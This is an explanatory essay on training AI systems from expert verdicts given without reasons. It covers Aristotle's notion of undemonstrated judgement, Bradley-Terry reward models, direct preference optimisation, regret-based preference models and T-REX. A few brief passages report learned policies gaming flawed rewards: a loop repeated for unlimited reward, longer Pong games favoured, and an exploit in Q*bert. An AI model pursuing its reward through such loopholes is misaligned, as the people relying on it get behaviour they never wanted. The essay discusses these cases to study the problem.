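# Whether expert judgement given without reasons can train AI systems

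## What is an undemonstrated expert judgement, and why train a system on it?

An undemonstrated expert judgement is a verdict that someone with a claim to know the field gives, without reasons, on how good or right something is. For example, an editor may prefer one draft to another, or an examiner may pass a thesis, without explaining why. Developers of AI systems collect these verdicts and use them as training material. The practice has its own mathematics, and it also revives an old debate in philosophy about when to believe people who do not explain themselves.

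Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *TIGER*. A PhD researcher reads a request for research ideas, such as "generate ideas on synthesizing LLM tool learning environments", along with some background literature and five candidate ideas, then marks each idea −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 according to how much they like or dislike it. The researcher contributes nothing else to the training data. Two PhD researchers each marked 2,000 ideas across 400 requests. Language models wrote all the ideas, and Gu and colleagues hid which model had written each one. They wanted to train a system to propose new ideas that suit the taste of the researcher who did the marking.

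### Two meanings of "demonstration"

The word "undemonstrated" comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, book VI, chapter 11 (1143b11–14). In W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle says we ought to attend to "the undemonstrated sayings and opinions of experienced and older people", and to those of people with practical wisdom, "not less than" to proofs, because "experience has given them an eye" and so they see correctly.

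By "undemonstrated" Aristotle means "without proof", and some English versions use the clearer word "unproved". His word for proof is *apodeixis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* explains as "a deduction that produces knowledge". The premises must be true, better known than the conclusion and prior to it, and they must give its cause. In *Aristotle's Demonstrative Logic*, Corcoran describes a chain of deductively evident steps that starts from premises known to be true, and contrasts it with persuasion, which produces only opinion. By that standard, almost nothing a doctor or an editor says at work counts as proved, even when they give a reason, as in "stay in bed, because you have a fever".

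Aristotle also thought that not everything people know can be proved. If people had to prove every premise before they could know it, they would need an endless series of further premises. He concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that proof starts from premises that people come to know in another way. In chapter 11 he includes the particular facts of a practical situation among the things people grasp without argument. He therefore does not count the lack of a proof against a judgement, though whether experience is enough to justify trust is a harder question.

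In machine learning, a demonstration is instead an example of somebody doing the task, which a learner can imitate. If the task is to come up with research ideas, a demonstration would be a good idea that the researcher had written out in full.

A researcher who gives an idea 2 out of 2 has not demonstrated anything in either sense, because they have neither proved that the idea is good nor written a good idea for others to copy. The score also contains much less than the "sayings and opinions" in the Greek text, since an experienced person's sayings would include maxims and advice in whole sentences. Although the Greek sentence was not about numerical scores, the subject takes its name and central claim from it.

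### How a verdict enters training

The *policy* is the system that developers are training to act or write. Gu and colleagues use Qwen3-8B, a small language model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The policy produces an output, the output earns a number called the *reward*, and training then changes the policy to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the field's use of the word "reward" to psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour.

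A person can't supply rewards by hand for long. Each update of the policy in the research-ideas system uses eight new ideas for each of 48 requests, or 384 ideas. The 2,000 marks that a PhD researcher gave would have lasted for about five updates. Gu and colleagues therefore first trained a *reward model*, a second, larger language model that reads a request and an idea and predicts the researcher's mark. The policy then trains on these predictions, with no further marks from the researcher.

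In that first stage the researcher's marks serve as *labels*. A label is the answer that comes with a training example, which the model learns to reproduce. It can differ from the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer. If ten people label a photograph of a wolf "dog", the label is "dog" but the ground truth is "wolf". With research ideas, it is much less obvious what the ground truth would be, or whether there is one.

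Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, has the same two stages. In the usual version, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, developers pool verdicts from many crowdworkers into one reward model. Gu and colleagues instead trained two reward models, one on each researcher's marks, on the premise that two competent people may want different things from a research idea.

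Demonstrations can also yield a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how someone behaves and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this problem closely related to learning a reward model, and notes that the literature on human feedback seldom mentions it. A reward model, though, is learned from people's judgements of things that already exist rather than from their behaviour.

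### The forms a verdict takes

Verdicts come in a handful of forms.

- A choice picks one item over another. *Learning to prefer* research directions is one use: in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), a researcher's taste shows itself through comparisons of two proposals at a time. Early work on language models had people choose from four completions of a text, and later work moved to pairs.
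- A ranking puts several items in order.
- A rating places one item on a fixed scale, as the PhD researchers did.
- An approval is a yes or a no on a single item, such as a psychiatrist passing or failing a chatbot's reply to a patient.

Numerical marks can be converted into rankings, comparisons or approvals. Suppose a researcher marks five ideas 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2. These marks give a ranking with one tie, and a winner in nine of the ten possible pairs. Treating marks above zero as approvals gives three approvals and two refusals. But a comparison can't be converted back into marks, because choosing the better of two bad ideas leaves the same record as choosing the better of two excellent ones.

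Ratings have their own weakness, since one person's 1 may be another person's 2. Comparisons avoid this problem, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts them into scores. Gu and colleagues use a simpler solution, leaving each reward model on the scale of the person it imitates.

All of these forms leave out the reasons for the judgement. In the same project, three language models also judged the ideas. Gu and colleagues asked each model for seven separate scores from 0 to 100, under headings such as novelty, significance, feasibility and excitement, and added the scores up. This is scoring against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A reader of these scores can see that an idea lost marks on feasibility, but can't tell from a PhD researcher's −1 whether the idea was old, impossible to test or dull.

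Some writers call a person's judgement "exemplary" when others hold that person up as a model of judging well. Before defining practical wisdom, Aristotle proposes to look at the people we credit with it, and he gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example. Calling someone an expert means claiming that they judge better than most people in some field, which evidence can support or undermine, while calling them exemplary gives them the role of a model for others to follow. Developers who train a policy on one person's verdicts put that person in this role, whether or not evidence shows that they judge better than most.

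### Why anyone trains on verdicts

The simplest reason to train a system on expert judgement is that many tasks have no mechanical check. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the right answer, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Gu and colleagues point out that research ideas have no single criterion of correctness to base a reward on. The closest substitute would be to carry out the proposed studies and see the results, which is far too slow and expensive to do for every idea a policy produces in training.

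Lambert makes the same point with two chatbots' answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One can look up who the president of the United States is, but not which poem is better, so someone has to judge. Reinforcement learning was not developed for such tasks. Its mathematics draws heavily on control engineering, where the goal can be as definite as using the least energy over a run. Lambert and colleagues stress that developers applied much the same methods to language, where the goal is often vague, and developers use human verdicts in place of a definite goal.

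Verdicts also suit tasks where good work is hard to produce but easier to recognise. Plenty of people who could not write a decent poem can tell one from doggerel. Aristotle distinguished judging from deciding what to do. In his account, practical wisdom issues commands about what to do, whereas the quality he calls understanding "only judges" what somebody else has said. Judging still takes effort. Gu and colleagues describe marking research ideas as time-consuming, since the judge has to grasp what each idea proposes and how it relates to earlier work. Two PhD students nevertheless managed 2,000 verdicts each, and it is hard to imagine either of them writing that many research ideas worth imitating.

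In other cases, experts cannot write down what they look for. If they could, a developer might use the rule instead of the verdicts. The *Ethics* again has an example, in the first chapter of book VI. Someone asks which medicines to take and is told to take those that the medical art prescribes, in the way that someone who possesses the art would. This advice is true, but it becomes useful only once a good doctor has ruled on some actual cases. In a later chapter, a man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. The second man has the right answer for the case in front of him but no theory behind it, which is roughly the position of an expert who can judge cases better than he can explain his judgements.

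Developers can combine written criteria with an expert's unexplained judgement, which covers what the criteria leave out. In the research-ideas system, the reward starts from the mark the researcher is predicted to give and subtracts penalties based on written criteria. A separate language model scores every idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each shortfall lowers the reward. The reward also drops for ideas that are too long or ignore the required format.

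### Two separate questions

Whether training on unexplained expert verdicts works depends partly on whether the verdicts are right, and that depends partly on what they are for. Gu and colleagues try to match each researcher's preferences and deliberately impose no common definition of a good idea, so for their purpose a researcher's mark is close to right by definition. The mark can still be wrong. Lambert notes that preferences drift over time, that they may shift while a person labels a long series of examples, and that the way a screen displays the options affects the choice. Much more can go wrong when the purpose is good science or a safe reply to a patient, because an expert may be consistent and confident but mistaken.

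A system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct verdict. When the PhD researchers marked their ideas, they had the background literature in front of them, but the reward models trained on their marks received only the request and the idea. Suppose a researcher gave an idea −2 because one of the papers showed that somebody had already done it. The reward model must connect the −2 to the wording of the idea without seeing that paper. It may encode enough about the field to do so, or it may learn a phrase that unoriginal ideas tend to share and then mark down original ideas that use it. Gu and colleagues guard against one version of this problem, in which persuasive wording raises the reward by itself, by having another language model rewrite every idea in plain, restrained prose before the reward model scores it.

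## How does a verdict become a reward?

Developers usually turn verdicts into rewards by collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and training the policy against that model's scores. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the method to work on games and robotics in 2017. Researchers applied it to text summarization in 2020 and then to InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT.

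### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a strength, which is a positive number, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

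P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This probability is the *logistic function* of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the scores, developers take a language model and alter its last step so that it outputs a single number. It scores the chosen item and the rejected item separately. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write out the standard *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each pair it is

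loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen item scores 1 higher than the rejected item, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected item scores 1 higher. Each pair pushes on the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong result, which is 0.27 when the chosen item leads by 1 and 0.73 when the rejected item does. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

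The formula also predicts judgements about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose a judge picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that the judge will pick A over C 88% of the time.

Suppose instead that the judge picks A over C only 60% of the time. That implies a gap of 0.4 between A and C, but the other two results imply a gap of 2, so no single scale fits all three. If the data hold equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts neighbours about 0.47 apart. It predicts 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C, all of which are wrong. Even a careful judge can produce results like these. An editor might compare two similar drafts on style but two very different drafts on accuracy, in which case the three comparisons don't measure the same thing.

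Developers would rarely notice such a misfit directly. Large projects typically collect only one verdict per pair, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, so nobody observes a figure like 73% for any particular pair. The reward model arrives at its percentages by generalising from similar pairs that received different verdicts.

### What the scores leave open

Only differences between scores enter the formula. If a reward model added 100 to every score, it would fit the verdicts equally well. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because judges compare answers to the same prompt. Giving two goldfish poems 7 and 6 and two answers about tax 2 and 1 fits the verdicts as well as giving the poems 2 and 1 and the tax answers 7 and 6. A trained reward model will produce specific scores for both pairs, but the verdicts don't determine how the poems compare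 with the tax answers. A developer therefore can't pick a score, say 5, and treat everything above it as good enough. As Oprea and Bâra put it, the model learns how to rank two options and not what makes a response good in an absolute sense.

The size of the gap between two items' scores reflects how reliably the judge picks one over the other, which may have little to do with how much better the judge thinks it is. An editor who always prefers the draft with one fewer typo pushes the reward model toward as wide a gap as an editor who always prefers a good draft to gibberish. If the judge's choice never varies, no finite gap fits best, because widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly further.

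The scores also do not separate the judge's reasons for choosing one reply over another, which may include correctness, safety, politeness or clarity. Lambert describes modelling preferences as, at best, compressing many dimensions into one number.

### How much a verdict can carry

A choice between two items carries at most 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of five items picks one of 120 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. The ranking gives a result for each of the ten pairs but carries less than 10 bits, because some results follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

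A mark on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits. Each PhD researcher in the project by Gu and colleagues gave 2,000 marks, which together carry at most 4,644 bits, or about 580 bytes, roughly the size of a plain text file of a hundred words.

These figures are upper limits. A verdict that one could have predicted with 73% confidence carries 0.84 bits on average, and some of that is the judge's own inconsistency, which a learner cannot use. Training on so little information can work only because the reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text. The verdicts have to adjust what it already encodes to fit one person's taste, which takes much less information than teaching it a field from nothing.

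### Using marks and rankings

A developer with a ranking of five items could split it into ten pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, or use a *listwise* loss, which handles all five together. One version, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. At each stage, an item's probability of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the items that remain. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with a probability of 67% and B then beats C with a probability of 73%, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49%. With only two items, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry.

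Gu and colleagues use a different listwise loss, based on marks. They convert the marks for the ideas under one request into shares that add up to 100%, with each idea's share proportional to e raised to its mark. A setting called the temperature controls how even the shares are. At a temperature of 1, marks of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2 become shares of about 55%, 20%, 20%, 3% and 1%. The reward model's predicted scores are converted in the same way, and training moves the resulting shares closer to those from the marks. Ideas with equal marks get equal shares, so ties need no special treatment.

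Adding a constant to all five predicted scores leaves the shares unchanged, so this loss can't determine the constant either. Gu and colleagues add a second term, a *Huber loss*, which compares each predicted score with the researcher's mark. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd marks don't dominate. The second term ties the scores to the researcher's own scale, which pairwise choices could not have done. The final reward subtracts up to 1 point for each of five quality criteria, so the scale of the taste scores affects how much taste the policy will give up for quality.

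### Training the policy

Gu and colleagues then freeze the reward model and train the policy with *group relative policy optimisation*. The policy writes eight ideas for a request, and a program compares each idea's reward with those of the other seven. Training makes the wording of ideas with above-average rewards more likely and the wording of the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. If all eight rewards are equal, the group has no effect.

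Comparing responses within a request also cancels the unknown constant. Rewards of 4, 3, 3 and 2 for one request, and 9, 8, 8 and 7 for another, both become +1, 0, 0 and −1 once the program subtracts each request's average. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for the second request's higher numbers.

*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from a common refinement of the three-step recipe, in which developers penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. For any reward r, one can work out which policy strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

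new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to that prompt add up to 1. Turning the equation round expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + β × log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it involves every possible answer. But Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Verdicts don't determine this constant anyway. Developers can therefore put the log ratios directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy until the chosen answers have gained probability relative to the rejected ones. Gehrmann describes this as using a language model's own probabilities to model rewards.

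With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. In an answer of 200 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time), raising the probability of each token by about 5% is enough to produce this change.

Direct preference optimisation saves a training stage, but developers lose the benefits of a separate reward model. Such a model can rank or filter the outputs of other systems, and Oprea and Bâra note that people can audit it independently of the policy. It can also score new outputs that the policy generates during training, whereas direct preference optimisation in its basic form learns only from pairs that somebody has already judged.

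### Reward models that write before they choose

The reward models described so far turn a text into a number with no visible steps in between. A generative reward model reads the prompt and two answers, writes an assessment, and ends by choosing one of the answers. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning on the same verdicts without reasons. A program compares the model's choice with the expert's verdict and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

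Suppose the model writes eight assessments of one pair, and six end with the expert's choice. If a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. The six matching assessments are each 0.25 above the average, and the other two are each 0.75 below it. Training makes the six more likely, including all the reasoning that led to the choice.

The model is rewarded when its assessment reaches the same choice as the expert. The reasoning isn't graded, so an assessment that reaches that choice for a silly reason gets the same reward as one that finds the expert's actual reason. A coin toss would also match the expert half the time. The model makes up the written reasons itself, and they are kept because they tended to lead to the expert's choice. Training on reasons that experts supply is a different method, covered in its own section below.

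### How strongly the judge prefers

Knowing which outcomes a judge prefers is not always enough to decide what to do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action always yields 0, while a risky action yields either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal chances. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who compares the outcomes without error will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so a learner could not work out whether to take the risk from any number of these verdicts.

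Judges could state how strongly they prefer one item, but this takes effort, and people are not always good at reporting it. Kaufmann and colleagues look for indirect signs, such as how quickly a person chose or how many judges agreed. They use only the order of these signs and, where people differ in habits such as speed, compare them only within one person's verdicts. If an annotator took one second over one pair and three seconds over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the gaps between the chosen and rejected items' scores, so that the pair with the stronger preference should get the wider gap. The method also adds an entry with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranked list of pairs, which pushes every chosen item to score higher than its rejected rival. With only one pair in the list, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry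 model.

On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers in which four people judged each pair.

| Sign of strength | Result on MultiPref data |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four judges | 3.0 percentage points better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models |
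| The judge's own report ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

Response times may have failed because the crowdworkers also had to fill in categories and justifications, which blurred the timing. Agreement between judges helped most, and with it the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry on the separate test. But agreement is only a proxy for strength of preference, since four judges may split evenly because nobody cares much or because both sides care a lot. A developer who wants to learn from one expert also cannot measure agreement unless that expert judges the same pairs repeatedly. Part of the benefit had nothing to do with strength. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, even random strength orderings beat a Bradley-Terry model trained for the same length of time, though that advantage disappeared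 on the separate test.

### Judging results or judging decisions

In robotics and games, judges often compare *segments*, short clips of a system at work, rather than finished items. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people instead judge how good the system's decisions were.

In one of their examples, a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so on the usual assumption a judge would be indifferent. Most people would pick the first clip. The second vehicle must retrace its two steps and still make the two it should have made, which leaves it 4 points worse off than if it had driven well. Knox and colleagues call this shortfall *regret*. Where chance plays no part,

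regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best total available at the end)

Their alternative keeps the logistic formula but replaces the gap in summed rewards with the gap in regret, so the judge tends to prefer the clip with less regret.

To test the idea, the researchers taught people recruited online a delivery game with known rewards, such as 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 verdicts from 50 people. Random guessing predicts these verdicts with an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model reduced the loss to 0.62, and the regret model reduced it to 0.57. This means the regret model assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57% to the verdicts people actually gave, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The regret model describes people's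 choices better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. With about 180 verdicts or more, both models led to near-perfect driving. The regret model had a clearer advantage when there were few verdicts.

The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people lack expertise. If so, the model should suit experts better than the people recruited to test it, though the experiment did not compare the two groups.

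The choice of assumption also determines whether the unknown constant affects the verdicts. If every step in the delivery example earned 2 more points, the vehicle would gain 1 point per step, and its best plan would be to keep driving and never arrive. A judge who compared the summed rewards of two clips of equal length would still give the same verdicts, because both sums would rise by the same amount. Under the regret model, the verdicts would change because different decisions would now be good.

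Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why the usual assumption can succeed even if it is wrong. They show that a reward model trained on regret-based verdicts learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. When developers mistake these scores for ordinary rewards, the best policy stays the same, and learning can be faster because each step's reward already shows whether the step was right. However, if errors in the learned scores make a loop of actions add up to slightly more than zero, the policy can earn an unlimited total by repeating the loop and never finishing.

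Two later papers respond to this criticism of summed rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still has its simulated judges go by summed rewards, but they compare whole runs instead of clips. Sums and regret lead to the same verdicts when complete runs begin from the same start and chance plays no part. *SP3O* (2026) keeps the clips and assumes a standard between sums and regret, in which judges also consider the situation at the end of a clip.

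For a chatbot, the dispute mostly changes what the score means. A single reply is a segment one step long, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the rival assumptions largely coincide for such segments. The difference should matter more when experts judge long conversations or stretches of an AI agent's work, where luck can make a sound decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well.

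Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to change how people judge to match it. Training people to judge by regret, or by summed rewards, brought their verdicts close to the chosen assumption. Rewording the question alone also changed some verdicts, but not reliably in every setting. When people had to apply their training to an unfamiliar task, the effect disappeared for one of the assumptions, possibly because the work was too tiring. A developer who wants experts to judge decisions rather than luck has reason to tell them so, and to check that they still do it when the task changes.

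## What does a verdict tell a learner that a demonstration or a rule does not?

Suppose an editor wants to teach a system to improve paragraphs, and a draft contains the sentence "The committee very quickly rejected the plan, which was extremely expensive." The editor could rewrite the paragraph, choose between two versions of it, or state a rule about adverbs. The publisher could instead record whether readers finish the page.

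| Signal | Example | What the expert must be able to do | What the learner can infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The rewritten paragraph | Write a good version | One version that the editor considers good | The learner copies the editor's limits and habits along with the improvements |
| Verdict | "B is better than A" | Recognise the better version | Which of the two ranks higher | Both may be bad, and any difference between them could explain the choice |
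| Rule | "Cut needless adverbs" | Put a standard into words | What to change in every paragraph with adverbs | It omits whatever the editor didn't think to mention, and someone must still decide which adverbs are needless |
| Outcome signal | Whether readers finish the page | Nothing, once someone has chosen what to measure | Which versions keep people reading | Readers may finish a page because it is short or scandalous |

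The rewrite gives the learner the most to work with, because it is a complete sentence to copy. It might read, "The committee rejected the plan within a day because it would cost £4 million." The editor has cut three adverbs, added two facts and made the cost the reason for the rejection, and the learner can't tell which of these changes mattered. The editor knew the two facts, but a learner that picks up the habit of adding figures without knowing the real ones may start to invent them.

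A verdict on which of two versions is better contains much less information than a demonstration or a rule, but whoever picks the versions can make it more precise. If the versions differ only in the word "very", a considered choice between them has to be about "very". In most training data, a language model wrote both versions and they differ in dozens of ways, so the verdict doesn't show which differences mattered.

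### How much one choice rules out

Developers usually train a language model on a demonstration by making each word in it more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so the alternatives become less probable, whether they are slightly weaker sentences or complete nonsense. The demonstration contains no bad paragraphs and doesn't show how bad any particular one would be.

A learner can still draw conclusions about the alternatives if it makes an assumption about the expert. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons and instructions alike as choices from a set of options. The chance that a person picks option c is

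P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r) over all the options)

where r is an option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks higher rewards. With two options and β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are everything that the person could have done.

Read this way, a demonstration is much stronger evidence than a comparison. Suppose the editor could have written any of 1,000 versions, and the 999 they didn't write are all as good as one another. With β at 1, the version they did write would need a lead of about 6.9 over the rest for the editor to produce it half the time, whereas a version in a two-way comparison needs no lead to win half the time.

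Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between a comparison and a demonstration with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two routes to a goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. The robot can infer that it should keep off the rug, but not that it should reach the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstrated route around the rug to the goal supports both conclusions, because the person could have stopped before the goal but didn't.

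The stronger conclusion from a demonstration depends on correctly guessing which options the expert considered. A comparison shows the learner the options, but with a demonstration the learner has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. For example, an editor with five minutes won't have considered 1,000 versions of a passage. A learner that assumes otherwise will conclude that the version on the page is better than all the others, including better ones that never occurred to the editor.

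Instructions work in the same way. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. Similarly, a learner told by an editor to "cut needless adverbs" could obey by deleting the whole paragraph, but it can rule out this reading by considering what else the editor might have said.

Approvals are implicit comparisons. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore model a punishment as the person choosing the performance they expected over the one they saw. An editor who expects little from a program may approve a paragraph they would refuse from a colleague, and may stop approving such paragraphs once the program improves.

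### What no amount of data can settle

Collecting more of the same feedback does not always help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. It compares two kinds of feedback by which reward functions each fails to distinguish. One kind is strictly less ambiguous than the other if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and some that the other doesn't.

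Demonstrations and comparisons can each fail where the other succeeds. Suppose an editor who never makes mistakes always writes version D. One possible reward function gives D, A and B scores of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 3, 1 and 2. Both predict that the editor will write D every time, so a million rewrites would not show whether A is better than B. One reliable verdict on A and B would. (An editor who made mistakes, and wrote A by mistake more often than B, would also give the answer away.)

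A demonstration can also teach a learner something that comparisons of outcomes cannot. In the previous section's gamble, a learner could not tell from even faultless comparisons of the outcomes whether the prize was worth the risk, but would know at once from watching a competent expert take the gamble or turn it down.

Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity in the reward matters only if it affects what the reward will be used for. Confusing A with B does no harm if the policy can write D. But a policy that can't write D has to produce A or B, and the demonstrations don't show which is better.

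A developer could therefore start with one kind of feedback and switch to the other. Jeon and colleagues calculated which kind would be expected to give a learner the most information about the reward at each stage. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were best later, for refining the estimate.

### Better play from bad examples

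Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually one that makes the behaviour appear close to the best possible. If the demonstrator plays badly, the learner will then play badly too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this problem by adding verdicts to the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, searches for a reward function that explains a ranking of poor performances from worst to best.

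Even a crude ranking rules out some useless reward functions. A function that gives 0 to everything makes every performance optimal, but a single pair in which one performance ranks above the other is enough to eliminate it, because it scores both the same.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they recorded 12 playthroughs by programs at different stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score display from the learner. For most of the games, they took short clips from pairs of playthroughs and assumed the clip from the higher-ranked playthrough was better. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained a new player to maximize the reward it predicted.

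The new player beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in seven games out of eight. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. A method that imitated the recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game. The reward model had learned what changes as play improves, and it kept rewarding those changes beyond the level of play in the demonstrations.

This kind of extrapolation can go wrong. In Hero, the new player scored 0, while the best demonstration scored over 13,000. In Pong, the reward model gave higher scores to longer games, even when nobody was winning. The new player's greatest success, 32,346 points in Q*bert against a best demonstration of 800, owed a lot to luck. The learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the player happened to find a trick it could repeat, which was to lure an enemy over the edge.

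The rankings in these tests were guaranteed to be correct, but an expert's would not be. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with crowdworkers, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better player. They took the most common of six answers for each pair. These verdicts agreed with the true scores between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In some simulated robot tasks, the researchers ranked performances without a judge, assuming that the learning program's later ones were better, and mostly got comparable results.

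The editor could likewise rank a dozen mediocre drafts instead of writing a good one. T-REX shows that a learner can do better than everyone who demonstrated the task, as long as someone can tell which demonstrations are better. Doing better than the person who ranks the drafts is a separate problem, which a later section discusses.

### When judging is simpler than producing

Like most systems that learn from human verdicts, T-REX first trains a reward model to score behaviour, then uses it to train a policy, which chooses actions. In theory, the extra stage should gain nothing. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the verdicts it learned from, and the policy's outputs come with no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, the two-stage method produces the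 same policy as direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. The conditions include perfect optimisation and reward models that can express exactly the same preferences as the policies.

In practice, the extra stage helped when Swamy and colleagues trained small language models to summarise online posts. One version learned directly from human comparisons of summaries. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 summaries that the language model wrote of each post, and then trained the language model on the top and bottom summaries. Both versions used the same training algorithm and started from the same model. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared summaries, the version with a reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher across the different numbers of human comparisons the researchers tried.

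They considered several explanations. One was that the extra summaries made optimisation easier simply by being numerous, but adding enough prompts to nearly triple the training set made almost no difference. The explanation that fitted all their results was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner needs fewer examples to learn something simple, so the comparisons are enough to train a decent judge but not to train a good writer directly. Once there is a judge, training the writer only requires searching among the ways of writing that some simple judge would rate best.

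Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze. A person can check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall even if they don't know which way to turn at every junction, which they would need to know to produce routes from anywhere in the maze. Direct preference optimisation uses the policy's own probabilities as a kind of reward, but the score for each word has to reflect everything that might follow it, so this reward is as complicated to learn as the policy itself.

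If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. The researchers arranged two such cases.

In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. The reward model improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at best. In the second, the better summary was the one that shared more words, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge must know the reference summary to apply this standard, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Here the reward model brought no improvement.

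An editor may prefer whichever draft is closer to a version they already have in mind. Showing the learner that version as a demonstration would then be quicker than hinting at it through verdicts. Verdicts make more sense when the editor can recognise a clear paragraph but has no particular one in mind.

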